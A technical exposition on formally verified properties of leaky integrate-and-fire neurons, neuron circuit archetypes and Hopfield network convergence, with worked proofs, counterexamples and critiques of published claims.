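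The theorem no longer holds if even one input is excitatory. Suppose the weights are −1 and 1/2, the leak factor is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. If both sources fire constantly, the potential falls to −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on towards −1, so the neuron would never fire in a simulation of this input, however long it ran. But if the inhibitory source is silent for the first two steps while the other source fires at both, the potential reaches 1/2 and then 3/4, and the neuron fires.

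### The delayer effect

The remaining theorems concern a neuron with a single input, meaning that every weight is 0 except possibly the weight w of one source. The weighted sum is then w if this source sends a spike and 0 if it doesn't. The input is a list of 0s and 1s.

If one spike is enough to reach the threshold, the neuron copies its input. In symbols, if N is initial, has a single input and satisfies w ≥ τ, then for every input list `inp`

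Output(inp) = inp ++ [0]

where `++` joins two lists. Because the lists are in reverse order, the final 0 is the output at time 0. In ordinary time order, for example, the input 0101011001 gives the output 00101011001. Bahrami and colleagues note that the human auditory system has neurons that relay signals in this way.

They call this a delay of one step because of the extra 0. The signal in position k of the input becomes the output in position k + 1. The equations number the first signal 1 and give a spike and the response to it the same time t, so for an isolated neuron the delay is only a matter of numbering. In a circuit the delay matters, because each neuron receives the outputs that the others produced at the previous step.

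The proof is by induction on the input list.

**Base case.** With no input, the output of an initial neuron is [0], which equals [] ++ [0].

**Induction step.** Suppose that Output(inp) = inp ++ [0] for some list `inp`, and let one more signal i arrive. `NextNeuron` adds a new output to the front of the list without changing the old ones, so we only need to show that the new output equals i. Let p be the potential before the new signal. There are four cases, depending on the signal and on whether the neuron has just fired.

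| New signal | Has the neuron just fired? | New potential | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | w, which is at least τ | 1 |
| 1 | no | w + r·p, which is at least w and so at least τ | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 0, which is less than τ | 0 |
| 0 | no | r·p, which is at most p and so less than τ | 0 |

In every case, the new output equals the new signal, so the output list is i :: (inp ++ [0]). This is the same list as (i :: inp) ++ [0], which completes the induction.

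The hypothesis that N is initial gives the base case. Because there is a single input, the weighted sum is either w or 0. The first two rows use w ≥ τ. The second also uses r·p ≥ 0, which follows from the theorem on non-negative potentials. That theorem applies because w ≥ τ > 0. The third row uses τ > 0. In the fourth, r·p ≤ p because r ≤ 1 and p ≥ 0, and p < τ because the neuron has not just fired.

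The 2025 proof is close to the 2018 one but uses a more exact invariant, that the potential is always either w or 0. If the neuron has just fired, no potential carries over. If it hasn't, its potential must have been 0, because w would have made it fire, so there is nothing to carry over. The new potential is therefore w after an input spike and 0 otherwise, which leaves two cases instead of four.

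Dropping any of the three hypotheses makes the theorem false. In these examples, the threshold is 1 and the leak factor is 1/2.

| Dropped hypothesis | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N is initial | w = 1, the potential starts at −2, and a spike arrives | The potential is 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no output spike |
| Single input | w = 1, a second source has weight −1/2, and both send a spike | The potential is 1/2, so there is no output spike |
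| w ≥ τ | w = 0.9, and a spike arrives | The potential is 0.9, so there is no output spike |

A simulation would reveal the last failure as soon as it included a spike. It would not reveal the failure with two sources if the second source stayed silent, because the neuron would then copy the first. Nor would it reveal the failure with the starting potential of −2 if it started from 0, as simulations normally do. Rocq accepts a neuron with potential −2 and output list [0] as a valid record, so the theorem has to exclude it. The same kind of unreachable state caused problems for k-induction in Kind 2.

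### The filtering effect

If one spike is not enough to reach the threshold, the neuron has to accumulate several, and it can never fire at two consecutive steps. Formally, let N be an initial neuron with a single input and w < τ. Then for every input list `inp`, all lists l₁ and l₂, and all outputs a₁ and a₂,

if Output(inp) = l₁ ++ [a₁; a₂] ++ l₂, then a₁ = 0 or a₂ = 0

The lists l₁ and l₂ can have any length, including zero, so a₁ and a₂ can be any two neighbours in the output list. Since the newest output comes first, a₁ is the later of the two.

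The induction has two base cases. With no input, the output list is [0], which has no neighbouring pair. After one signal, the output list is [a; 0] for some a, so its only pair contains a 0. This second case is separate because the induction step requires at least two signals.

For the induction step, suppose the claim holds for an input list with at least one signal, and let one more signal arrive. This adds one new pair to the output, made up of the new output a₁ and the previous output a₂. The induction hypothesis covers all the other pairs, so we only have to check this one.

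- If a₂ = 0, the claim holds whatever a₁ is.
- If a₂ = 1, the neuron has just fired, so the reset removes its old potential. The new potential is w if the new signal is 1 and 0 if the new signal is 0. Both are less than τ, so a₁ = 0.

The proof uses the inequality w < τ only at the end, when the new signal is 1, and uses τ > 0 when the new signal is 0. Because the neuron has a single input, only w can enter the sum. The hypothesis that N is initial gives the two base cases. The proof doesn't depend on the leak factor r, so the theorem would hold even if r were 5. When the neuron has just fired, the rule has no leak term, and when it hasn't, the new pair already contains a 0.

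With more than one input, the theorem fails even if every weight is below the threshold. For example, suppose two sources each have a weight of 0.6, the threshold is 1 and the leak factor is 1/2. If both sources spike at steps 1 and 2, the potential is 1.2 each time and the neuron fires twice in a row. In a simulation where the sources take turns, the potential would be 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, then reset and repeat. The neuron would fire every third step for as long as the simulation ran, which is consistent with the false theorem.

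Most neurons have many inputs, and the example shows that weights that are each below the threshold do not then guarantee the filter effect. The theorem therefore does not establish the 2018 claim by Bahrami and colleagues that most neurons in the human body have the filter effect because their input weights are below their thresholds. The same proof works for several inputs if the positive weights add up to less than the threshold, because the potential after a reset then never exceeds that total.

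The 2018 paper also describes a stronger form of the filter effect, in which the neuron fires on every nth input spike and ignores the others. In its example, with n = 3, the input 01110010101 produces the output 000010000001. The stronger form holds for a neuron that doesn't leak, where n is the smallest number of spikes whose weights add up to the threshold. It can fail for a neuron that leaks, because two spikes that reach the threshold when they are consecutive may not reach it with a silent step between them. The theorem in Coq states only that the neuron never fires twice in a row.

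### Delayer or filter

Since w is either at least τ or less than τ, every initial neuron with a single input has one of the two effects. Bahrami and colleagues state as a corollary that, for every such neuron and every input list, the output either copies the input or has no two neighbouring 1s. This wording alone would allow a neuron to copy some inputs and filter others, because the choice comes after "for every input list". The two separate theorems rule that out, because which one applies depends only on w and τ, which don't change with the input.

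De Maria and colleagues had Kind 2 check a version of this property, and the Lustre observer that they print expresses less than their description of it. At each step, the observer requires exactly one of two tests to succeed:

- The delayer test succeeds if the last two signals were both 1 and the neuron fired in response to each.
- The filter test succeeds unless the neuron fired at both of the last two steps.

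If the neuron has not fired twice in a row, the filter test succeeds and the delayer test fails, so the observer returns true for any input. If it has fired twice in a row, the filter test fails, and the observer returns true only if both signals were 1. After the first two steps, which the observer skips, the property therefore requires only that any two firings in a row follow two spikes in a row. A neuron that copied most spikes but occasionally missed one would satisfy it, although such a neuron is neither a delayer nor a filter. The equation Output(inp) = inp ++ [0] rules out this neuron because it requires every spike to be copied.

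### No more spikes out than in

The last theorem needs no condition on the weight. If N is initial and has a single input, then for every input list

number of 1s in Output(inp) ≤ number of 1s in inp

The proof is again by induction on the input list. With no input, both counts are 0. For each new signal, it is enough to show that the output count rises by no more than the input count.

If the new signal is 1, the input count rises by 1 and the output count rises by at most 1. If the new signal is 0, the neuron does not fire. Its new potential is 0 if it has just fired, and otherwise r·p, where p is the old potential and p < τ. If p is positive, r·p is at most p because r ≤ 1, and if p is zero or negative, r·p is at most 0. The new potential is therefore below the threshold in every case.

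The bound fails for a neuron with two inputs when both weights and the threshold are 1 and the sources take turns spiking for six steps. Each source sends three spikes, but the neuron fires six times. The bound would appear to hold in a simulation where the second source stayed silent, because the neuron would fire exactly as often as the first.

The bound does hold for several inputs if we count the spikes from all of them. After firing, the neuron carries nothing over, so its potential stays at 0, below the threshold, until another spike arrives. Each firing therefore requires at least one input spike that arrived after the previous firing, and no spike counts towards two firings. This argument doesn't use the leak factor, so the bound would hold even if r were greater than 1, but the step-by-step proof would fail. With r = 2, a weight of 1/2 and a threshold of 1, a single spike raises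 the potential to 1/2, and at the next step the potential doubles to 1 and the neuron fires without a new spike. The totals are one input spike and one output spike, which is consistent with the theorem, but the output count has risen at a step where the input count has not.

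## Circuits of neurons and the parameter values for which a behaviour is proved

A single neuron with one input either copies its input or never fires twice in a row. Two neurons in a loop can also keep firing after their input has stopped, or turn a constant input into a rhythm. The weights, thresholds and leak factors determine which of these happens, so each theorem about a circuit has a parameter condition, a set of inequalities on these values that the proof assumes.

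### The circuit record

Bahrami and colleagues define a circuit in Rocq as a record called `NeuroCircuit`, with three fields of data and three proofs about the data.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `Time` | The number of steps so far |
| `ListNeuro` | The list of neurons |
| `SupplInput` | The number of external sources of input |
| `IdNeuroDiff` | A proof that no two neurons have the same identifier |
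| `IdInfLen` | A proof that every identifier is smaller than the number of neurons |
| `TimeNeuro` | A proof that every neuron's output list has length `Time` + 1 |

Together, `IdNeuroDiff` and `IdInfLen` ensure that the identifiers of n neurons are exactly 0 to n − 1. External sources are numbered from n upwards. The record has no field for the wiring because each neuron's `Weights` function contains its connections.

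The function `NextStepC` advances a circuit by one step. It collects the newest output of every neuron and the current signal from every external source, then applies `NextNeuron` to all the neurons at once. Each neuron's update therefore uses the outputs from before the step, so a spike takes one step to pass from one neuron to the next. The order of the neurons in the list does not affect the result.

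A circuit is initial if all its neurons are initial. All the theorems below concern initial circuits. Their proofs use the earlier theorems about single neurons, which the library extends to neurons inside circuits.

### An archetype as a predicate

The library defines each archetype as a predicate on circuits, which is a statement about a circuit c that is true of some circuits and false of others. For example, `Series c` is the statement that c is a simple series, in which each neuron passes its output to the next. It is a record whose four fields are all proofs.

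| Field | What it proves about a circuit of n neurons |
|---|---|
| `OneSupplementS` | There is exactly one external source |
| `ExistsNeuronS` | There is at least one neuron |
| `FirstNeuronS` | Neuron 0 has a positive weight for the external source and weight 0 for every neuron |
| `UniqueWeightS` | Neuron m + 1 has a positive weight for neuron m and weight 0 for every other source |

In a series of three neurons, the external source has number 3, and the weights must have these signs:

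| | From 0 | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 (external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Neuron 1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |

If neuron 2 also connected back to neuron 1, the row for neuron 1 would contain two nonzero weights. `UniqueWeightS` would then be false, so theorems about series would not apply. The circuit would still be a valid `NeuroCircuit`, and theorems about all circuits would apply to it.

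The predicate depends on how the neurons are numbered as well as how they are connected. A chain from neuron 2 to neuron 1 to neuron 0 is not a `Series`, although it behaves like one. Bahrami and colleagues are working on an equivalence relation that would match an archetype to its renumbered versions.

### The seven archetypes

De Maria and colleagues studied six archetypes in 2017, and the 2025 library adds the positive loop.

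| Archetype | Wiring | Neurons | Behaviour proved in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple series | Each neuron excites the next | Any number | The input arrives later at each neuron |
| Series with multiple outputs | The same, but every neuron's output counts as an output of the circuit | Any number | The same theorem |
| Parallel composition | Neuron 0 excites all the others | Any number | The input arrives at neuron 0, then at all the others together |
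| Positive loop | Two neurons excite each other | 2 | Silence, alternation or permanent firing, depending on the input |
| Negative loop | Neuron 0 excites neuron 1, which inhibits neuron 0 | 2 | A four-step rhythm under constant input |
| Inhibition of a behaviour | Neuron 0 inhibits neuron 1 | 2 | None |
| Contralateral inhibition | Two neurons inhibit each other | 2 | One neuron fires permanently and the other falls silent |

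The simple series and the series with multiple outputs share one predicate, because the library can look up the output of any neuron in a circuit. The library defines inhibition of a behaviour but has no theorem about it. In the last two archetypes, each neuron has its own external source.

### Delays

Let x(t) be the external signal at step t. In a series where every neuron's weight is at least its threshold, neuron k has this output for every input sequence:

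- x(t − k) at every time t > k
- 0 at every time t ≤ k

For example, if the input is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the third neuron (number 2) outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 from time 0 to 9. The last two inputs have not reached it yet. In the library, the output at time 0 counts as part of the delay, so neuron k has a delay of k + 1 steps.

The proof is by induction on k. Neuron 0 copies the external input, by the delayer theorem for single neurons. If the claim holds for neuron k, then neuron k + 1 copies the output of neuron k one step later, by the same theorem.

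The condition on the weights is also needed. Suppose that neuron j is the first whose weight is below its threshold. If the input is a single spike, it travels along the chain to neuron j and stops there, so neuron j and all later neurons stay silent instead of repeating the input. The neurons before j still repeat it, but the theorem does not cover them because it requires the condition for the whole chain.

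In a parallel composition, neuron 0 repeats the input and every other neuron repeats it one step later. The theorem for this circuit requires the condition only for neuron 0 and the neuron whose output it describes.

### The positive loop

In the two-neuron circuits, A is neuron 0 and B is neuron 1. In the positive loop, A receives spikes from outside and from B, and B receives spikes from A. Bahrami and colleagues prove three theorems about this loop, one for each kind of input in the table, assuming that the weight of each of these three connections is at least the threshold of the receiving neuron. The outputs run from time 1 to time 7.

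| Input | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| No spikes: 0000000 | 0000000 | 0000000 |
| One spike: 0010000 | 0010101 | 0001010 |
| Two spikes in a row: 0011000 | 0011111 | 0001111 |

If the input contains a single spike, the two neurons fire alternately forever. Two successive spikes after any number of 0s make both neurons eventually fire at every step, whatever the later input.

One fact explains all three. No weight is negative, so no potential is ever negative, and a single spike from either source brings A to its threshold. Without a spike, A's potential cannot rise, and A stays silent. Since B repeats A's output one step later, A fires at step t exactly when

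x(t) = 1 or A fired at step t − 2

Each spike from outside therefore makes A fire at every second step from then on, at even steps if the spike arrived at an even step and at odd steps otherwise. Once A has received at least one spike at an even step and one at an odd step, it fires at every step from then on.

Two successive spikes always include one of each, but spikes that are not successive can too. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 also leads to permanent firing, while 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 only produces alternation. The three theorems cover neither input, but the behaviour for both follows from the fact about A.

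Bahrami's thesis proves permanent firing for a narrower class of inputs, the repeated pattern 0, 1, 1. It then states, leaving the proof for later, that the first neuron in a loop of n neurons fires permanently from time n. This is false for the same input when n = 3. In a loop of three, the first neuron fires at step t when x(t) = 1 or when it fired at step t − 3. The input is 0 at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, so the neuron does not fire at any of those steps. The claim would be true if the input had three successive spikes.

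### Proof of the negative loop's rhythm

In the negative loop, B inhibits A instead of exciting it. Under constant input, A fires and makes B fire. B's spikes then silence A, so B also falls silent, and A can fire again.

Let a be the weight of A's external input and b the weight of its input from B, so a is positive and b is negative. Their sum s = a + b is what A's potential gains when both send a spike. Let r and τ be A's leak factor and threshold. The theorem assumes that the external signal is 1 at every step, that B's weight is at least B's threshold, and that

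a ≥ τ, s ≥ 0 and (1 + r)·s < τ

It concludes that, in a run of any length, A's outputs from time 0 repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 and B's repeat 0, 0, 1, 1.

For the proof, note first that B copies A's output one step later, because B has a single input and its weight reaches the threshold. We only need to follow A. The invariant concerns every fourth time step:

*At time 4k, neither neuron fires, and A's potential q satisfies 0 ≤ q < τ.*

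**Base case.** At time 0, both outputs and both potentials are 0.

**Induction step.** Suppose that the invariant holds at time 4k. The next four steps are as follows.

| Time | Did B fire one step earlier? | Carried over by A | A's new potential | A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k + 1 | no | r·q | a + r·q | 1 |
| 4k + 2 | no | nothing, because A fired | a | 1 |
| 4k + 3 | yes | nothing, because A fired | s | 0 |
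| 4k + 4 | yes | r·s | (1 + r)·s | 0 |

At time 4k + 1, the potential is at least a because r and q are not negative. Since a ≥ τ, A fires. At time 4k + 2, the potential is exactly a, so A fires again. At time 4k + 3, the potential is s. Since s ≥ 0, we have s ≤ (1 + r)·s < τ, so A stays silent. At time 4k + 4, the potential is (1 + r)·s, which is also below τ, so A stays silent again.

B copies A's output from time 4k + 3, which is 0, so B doesn't fire at time 4k + 4 either. A's potential at that time is (1 + r)·s, which is at least 0 and below τ. The invariant therefore holds at time 4(k + 1), which completes the induction. The table gives A's outputs between these times, and B repeats each one a step later.

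Bahrami and colleagues arrange the Rocq proof differently but use the same calculations. They add one input signal at a time and split the proof into cases by the remainder when the number of signals is divided by 4.

### How the leak factor changes the rhythm

If the external weight is 1, the inhibitory weight is −0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and B always follows A, then s = 0.4, and the condition (1 + r) × 0.4 < 0.5 holds only when r is below 0.25. The table compares a loop that meets this condition with one that doesn't.

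| Time | Potential of A, r = 0.2 | Output | Potential of A, r = 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The runs first differ at step 4. In both loops, inhibition leaves A with a potential of 0.4 at step 3, just below the threshold. With r = 0.2, too little of that potential remains at step 4 to make A fire. With r = 0.5, half of it remains, and the new potential of 0.6 is enough. A then repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, so its period is three steps instead of four.

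De Maria and colleagues state the four-step rhythm for a negative loop of two delayers, with no condition on the leak factor or the strength of inhibition. Both loops in the table meet their definition of two delayers, since each neuron would copy its excitatory input if there were no inhibition, so the general statement is false in the Rocq model. It is also false for their Lustre neuron. With their printed threshold of 105, an external weight of 20 and an inhibitory weight of −12, A's potential is 80 at step 3 and 80 + 40 = 120 at step 4, so A fires too early. Kind 2 confirmed the rhythm only for suitable parameter values, so its results do not conflict with this counterexample.

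The library also has a simpler theorem for b = −a, the special case of the theorem above in which inhibition exactly cancels the external input. Here s = 0, so s ≥ 0 holds and (1 + r)·s = 0 is below the threshold. The rhythm therefore appears for every leak factor r between 0 and 1.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Now take an external weight of 0.8, an inhibitory weight of −1, a leak factor of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Neither theorem applies, because the weights do not cancel and their sum, −0.2, is negative. From step 1 on, A's potential is

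0.8, 0.8, −0.2, −0.24, 0.752, 0.8, −0.2, −0.24, 0.752, …

Neuron A fires whenever the potential is at least 0.5, so its outputs still follow the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0. The negative potential left by inhibition lowers the next value from 0.8 to 0.752, which is far above the threshold. The reset after that spike removes the remaining potential, so the same values recur forever.

The theorems in the library show that their conditions are sufficient for the behaviour. This example shows that s ≥ 0 is not necessary, because the behaviour also occurs for some s < 0.

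The table in the proof also yields a condition that is both. At the end of each round of four steps, A's potential is (1 + r)·s. Call this value q. If B's weight is at least B's threshold, the four-step rhythm occurs exactly when

a ≥ τ, q < τ and a + r·q ≥ τ

The last inequality ensures that A can start a new round despite any negative potential left over from the previous one. If s ≥ 0, this inequality follows from a ≥ τ. If s < 0, then q < τ holds automatically, but the last inequality must be checked separately. In the example, q = −0.24 and a + r·q = 0.752.

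To see that each inequality is necessary, suppose that one fails and find the first wrong output.

| What fails | First wrong output of A |
|---|---|
| a ≥ τ | A is silent at step 1 |
| B's weight is at least B's threshold | A fires at step 3, because B has not responded to A's first spike |
| q < τ | A fires at step 3 or step 4 |
| a + r·q ≥ τ | A is silent at step 5 |

So if the rhythm fails at all, it fails within five steps. For any one set of parameters, a five-step simulation is therefore enough to show whether the rhythm holds, whereas no fixed number of steps was enough to test the slowly charging neuron. The proof is still needed to show that five steps are enough.

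For an external weight of 0.8, a leak factor of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the conditions cover these inhibitory weights:

| Condition | Inhibitory weights covered |
|---|---|
| Weights that cancel | −0.8 only |
| Library's condition on the leak | From −0.8 up to, but not including, about −0.383 |
| Sufficient and necessary condition | From −1 up to, but not including, about −0.383 |

The library's condition is exact at the weak end of this range, where inhibition fails to keep A silent for two steps, but too strict at the strong end. For an external weight of 1, it would be exact at both ends, because no weight can be lower than −1 and so s can never be negative.

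Bahrami's thesis makes the opposite mistake by stating that the rhythm holds for every loop whose inhibitory weight is at least as strong as the external one (s ≤ 0). It leaves the proof as future work, but the statement is false. With an external weight of 0.5, an inhibitory weight of −1, a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, A's potential falls to −0.5 at step 3 and −0.75 at step 4. At step 5 it is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, so A does not fire. A fires at steps 6 and 7, and the pattern becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

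The thesis argues that A stays silent whenever both of its inputs spike. This is correct, but A must also fire once inhibition ends. Here the external weight only just reaches the threshold, so any leftover negative potential delays the next spike.

All these conditions assume constant input, though the theorems cover runs of every length. De Maria and colleagues looked for other repeating inputs that make the negative loop oscillate and found, for example, that the input pattern 11001 can produce the output pattern 11000. The library has no theorem for such inputs.

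### Winner takes all

Two neurons that inhibit each other can settle into a state where one fires constantly and keeps the other silent. Bahrami and colleagues give an example from the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, where two groups of neurons that inhibit each other control active and passive responses to fear.

Each neuron now has an external weight and an inhibitory weight. Write a_A and b_A for A's weights, s_A for their sum and τ_A for A's threshold, and similarly for B. The theorem assumes that both external signals are 1 at every step and that

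s_A ≥ τ_A, a_B ≥ τ_B and s_B ≤ 0

It concludes that A fires at every step from time 1 on, while B fires at time 1 and never again.

The proof takes the two neurons in turn, starting with A. At step 1, A's potential is a_A. This is greater than s_A because b_A is negative, and s_A is at least τ_A, so A fires. At every later step, A has just fired and carries over no potential. Its potential is a_A if B was silent at the previous step and s_A if B fired. Both values are at least τ_A, so A fires at every step.

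B fires at step 1, because A has not yet inhibited it. From step 2 on, B receives an inhibitory spike from A at every step. Its potential at step 2 is s_B, which is not positive, and each later step adds s_B to what remains of the previous potential. The potential therefore never rises above 0, and B does not fire again.

None of the three inequalities is necessary for A to win. The inequality a_B ≥ τ_B only makes B fire at step 1. If it fails, B never fires and A still wins.

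The inequality s_B ≤ 0 is stricter than necessary. After its one spike, B behaves like a neuron that receives a constant input of weight s_B. As with the slowly charging neuron, it stays silent if s_B ≤ (1 − r_B)·τ_B, where r_B > 0 is B's leak factor. If B's leak factor and threshold are both 0.5, s_B can be as high as 0.25.

A can still win later even if s_A < τ_A. Suppose both neurons have a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, A's weights are 1 and −0.6, and B's are 0.5 and −1. Then s_A is 0.4, which is below the threshold.

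| Time | Potential of A | Output of A | Potential of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.375 | 0 |

Each neuron silences the other at step 2. At step 3 neither receives an inhibitory spike, but B starts from a more negative potential than A and stays silent. From then on A fires at every step and B never fires again.

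Bahrami's thesis states a version with a weaker condition for the winner, s_A ≥ 0 instead of s_A ≥ τ_A in this notation. This statement is again left to be proved later, and it is also false. Two identical neurons with weights 1 and −1 satisfy the condition, since both sums are 0, but neither can win because identical neurons with identical inputs always behave the same way. With thresholds of 0.5, both fire at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and are silent in between.

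The argument about B also applies to inhibition of a behaviour, the archetype without a theorem in the library. In this archetype A receives no inhibition, so under constant input it fires at every step if its weight is at least its threshold. If s_B ≤ 0 as well, B fires at most once. De Maria and colleagues list a theorem of this kind among their earlier results in Coq, so its absence from the new library is not a limitation of the method.

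### Proved regions and sampled values

In 2022, De Maria and colleagues compared their map of inhibitory weights for contralateral inhibition with a map for the same circuit plus one delayer between the first neuron and the second. The delayer enlarged the area where neither neuron had won within four steps. To their surprise, the first neuron won more often than the second within those steps, although its inhibition now arrived later. They hoped to prove how the areas without a winner behave.

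A theorem covers a region instead of separate points. Suppose that both neurons have an external weight of 0.75, a threshold of 0.5 and a leak factor of 0.5. The library's theorem then proves that A wins whenever

- A's inhibitory weight is at least −0.25 and below 0, and
- B's inhibitory weight is between −1 and −0.75.

This region is one sixteenth of the square of possible pairs, and swapping the names of the neurons gives another sixteenth where B wins. The looser condition on s_B extends B's range to −0.5 and doubles each region. The symmetry argument rules out a winner at every point on the diagonal where the two weights are equal, including points between those shown on a plot.

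These theorems do not cover the remaining pairs. If the map shows a winner for one of those pairs, that is a reason to look for a more general theorem, as the example with weights 0.8 and −1 was for the negative loop.

However finely the parameters are sampled, the values between sample points remain untested. For the negative loop with weights 1 and −0.6, testing leak factors in steps of 0.1 shows only that the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The inequality shows that it is exactly 0.25 and that the rhythm fails at that value. The loop has seven parameters (three weights, two thresholds and two leak factors), so testing even ten values of each in every combination would require ten million runs.

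## Proving that a network settles: Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and the perceptron

Most of the theorems so far concern properties that hold at every step, such as a potential that is never negative. A convergence theorem instead states that the network's state eventually stops changing, meaning that there is a time N such that the state at every later time is the same as the state at time N. The theorem need not give the value of N, which may depend on the network's initial state.

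An invariant alone does not prove convergence. For example, "every neuron is either on or off" holds at every step whether the network settles or keeps changing forever. The usual proof adds a quantity that falls whenever the state changes. It also has to show that this quantity can fall only finitely many times, because some quantities keep falling forever. When the slowly charging neuron with weight 0.1 receives constant input, the gap between its potential and its threshold shrinks at every step but never closes.

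### The Hopfield network and its energy

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) proposed a network of simple neurons as a model of memory. The network starts from a partial or damaged version of a stored pattern and updates its neurons until it reaches a stable state, in which no neuron would change if updated. Ideally, this state is the complete pattern.

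Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, proved in Lean 4 that such networks settle. In their version, neuron u has a state s_u, which is +1 or −1, and a threshold θ_u. Unlike a spiking neuron, it has no potential that carries over from one step to the next. To update neuron u, add up the states of the other neurons, each multiplied by the weight w_uv of the connection from neuron v:

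net_u = sum of w_uv·s_v over all v ≠ u

When neuron u updates, its state s_u becomes +1 if net_u ≥ θ_u and −1 otherwise. The weights are symmetric (w_uv = w_vu), no neuron connects to itself, and only one neuron updates at a time.

The quantity that falls is the energy:

E = −(sum of w_uv·s_u·s_v over all pairs of neurons) + (sum of θ_u·s_u over all neurons)

Suppose that an update changes neuron u from s_old to s_new. Only the terms that contain s_u change. Because the weights are symmetric, these terms add up to −s_u·(net_u − θ_u), so

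E_new − E_old = (s_old − s_new)·(net_u − θ_u)

- If the neuron changes from +1 to −1, the first factor is 2 and net_u is below θ_u, so the energy falls.
- If the neuron changes from −1 to +1, the first factor is −2 and net_u is at least θ_u. The energy falls if net_u is above θ_u and stays the same if they are equal.

The case of equality, a tie, needs an extra argument, because the energy alone does not rule out a cycle through states of equal energy. A neuron that changes at a tie changes to +1, so the number of +1s rises. Every change therefore either lowers the energy or keeps it the same and adds a +1, so the network can never return to an earlier state. Since n neurons have only 2ⁿ states, the network can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times.

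### An example with three neurons

Let the weight between A and B be 2, between A and C 1, and between B and C −1, with all thresholds 0. Writing A, B and C for the states of the neurons, we have

net_A = 2B + C, net_B = 2A − C, net_C = A − B

E = −2AB − AC + BC

The network starts with A at +1 and the other two at −1, and the neurons take turns in alphabetical order.

| Neuron updated | Its net input | State (A, B, C) afterwards | Energy |
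|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | +1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| A | −3 | −1, −1, −1 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1, −1, +1 | −2 |
| A | −1 | −1, −1, +1 | −2 |
| B | −3 | −1, −1, +1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1, −1, +1 | −2 |

The last three updates change nothing, so the state is stable. C's first update is a tie, so C becomes +1, which raises the number of +1s from zero to one without changing the energy. If the rule were to switch at a tie instead of choosing +1, C would switch at each of its updates forever.

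The final state depends on the order of the updates. From the same start, the order B, C, A leads to +1, +1, +1, which is also stable. The convergence theorem applies to both runs but does not show which stable state a network will reach.

### Networks that never settle

Dropping any of the three conditions on the network makes the theorem false. The thresholds in these examples are 0.

| Dropped condition | Example | Result |
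|---|---|---|
| Symmetric weights | A's weight from B is 1, B's weight from A is −1, and they take turns | A copies B, B takes the opposite of A, and the network cycles through all four states |
| One update at a time | Two neurons joined by a weight of −1 both start at +1 and update together | Both switch to −1, then both to +1, and so on |
| No self-connections | One neuron has a weight of −1 to itself | It switches at every update |

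The first example has the same wiring as the negative loop, and the second behaves like the two identical spiking neurons that inhibit each other.

Networks with asymmetric weights generally have no energy function for the whole network, as *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) notes. Some still settle, and when Hopfield simulated networks of 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights, they most often reached a stable state. Occasionally a network alternated between two states or wandered within a small group of them. A few simulations could easily have suggested that networks don't need symmetric weights to settle.

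### The missing condition on the update order

While writing the Lean proof, Cipollina and colleagues found that the theorem holds only if every neuron keeps getting turns to update, a condition that textbooks omit. The energy argument shows that the network changes only finitely many times. Without the condition, the state after the last change may not be stable, because a neuron that would change might never get another turn.

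Suppose the three-neuron network starts at +1, −1, −1 again, but only C ever updates. C has net input 2, so it changes to +1. The network then remains at +1, −1, +1 forever, with energy 0. That state is not stable, because A has net input −1 and updating A would change its value.

Updating every neuron once is not enough either. Suppose the network starts at −1, +1, +1 and updates C, then A, then B, and from then on only A and B. C changes to −1 and A changes to +1. This makes C's net input 0, so C would change back to +1 if it were updated again, but it never is.

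The condition in Lean is called fairness:

```
def fair (useq : ℕ → U) : Prop :=
  ∀ u n, ∃ m ≥ n, useq m = u
```

Here `useq` gives the neuron that updates at each step. Every neuron u must update infinitely often, meaning that for every step n, u updates at some step m ≥ n. After the network's last change, every neuron eventually updates again without changing, so the state is stable. With this condition, the theorem holds for any number of neurons and for all symmetric weights, thresholds and starting states.

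Hopfield's original model meets the condition, though he doesn't name it. Each neuron updates at random times at a fixed average rate, so with probability 1 it updates infinitely often. Later accounts often require only that neurons update asynchronously, meaning one at a time. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) gives asynchronous updates and symmetric weights as sufficient for convergence in finite time. That statement is false as written, but the omission does little harm in practice because most programs go through all the neurons in turn or choose them at random.

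### How long settling can take

A fair order can delay C's turn by any finite number of steps, so no bound on the settling time holds for all fair orders.

Cipollina and colleagues prove that a network of n neurons reaches a stable state within n·2ⁿ updates when the neurons update in a fixed cyclic order. If a full round changes nothing, the state is stable. Otherwise, the network leaves at least one of its 2ⁿ states during the round and cannot return to it. The bound is 24 updates for three neurons, and the network in the table needed three. For 100 neurons, the bound is more than 10³² updates, too many to be useful in practice.

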